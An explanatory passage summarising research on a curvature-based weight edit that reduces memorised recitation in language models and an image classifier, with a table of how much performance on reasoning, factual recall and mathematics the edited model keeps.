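The curvature edit worked on quotations that weren't used to design it, which suggests that it removed something common to much recitation. But the simpler edit worked about as well, so these figures alone don't show that curvature was needed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weakest components may happen to lie along directions of low curvature, though they didn't test this directly.

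The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in two other models. In a one-billion-parameter version of the model, it cut exact recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. In an image classifier trained with some random labels, both edits reduced memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for the simpler edit. The method did rely on some labelled examples, because the researchers used known memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

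The effects on other abilities were uneven. These are the shares of its original performance that the seven-billion-parameter model kept:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while it hardly changed for some of the most common kinds of fact. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

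Deleting the weights changed what the model could do, but the curvature only sorted the weights by how widely the model uses them. The researchers learned what the flat directions did by testing the edited model on tasks they already understood. They also can't say why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with a precise method that few other tasks use, and either would look flat on average.
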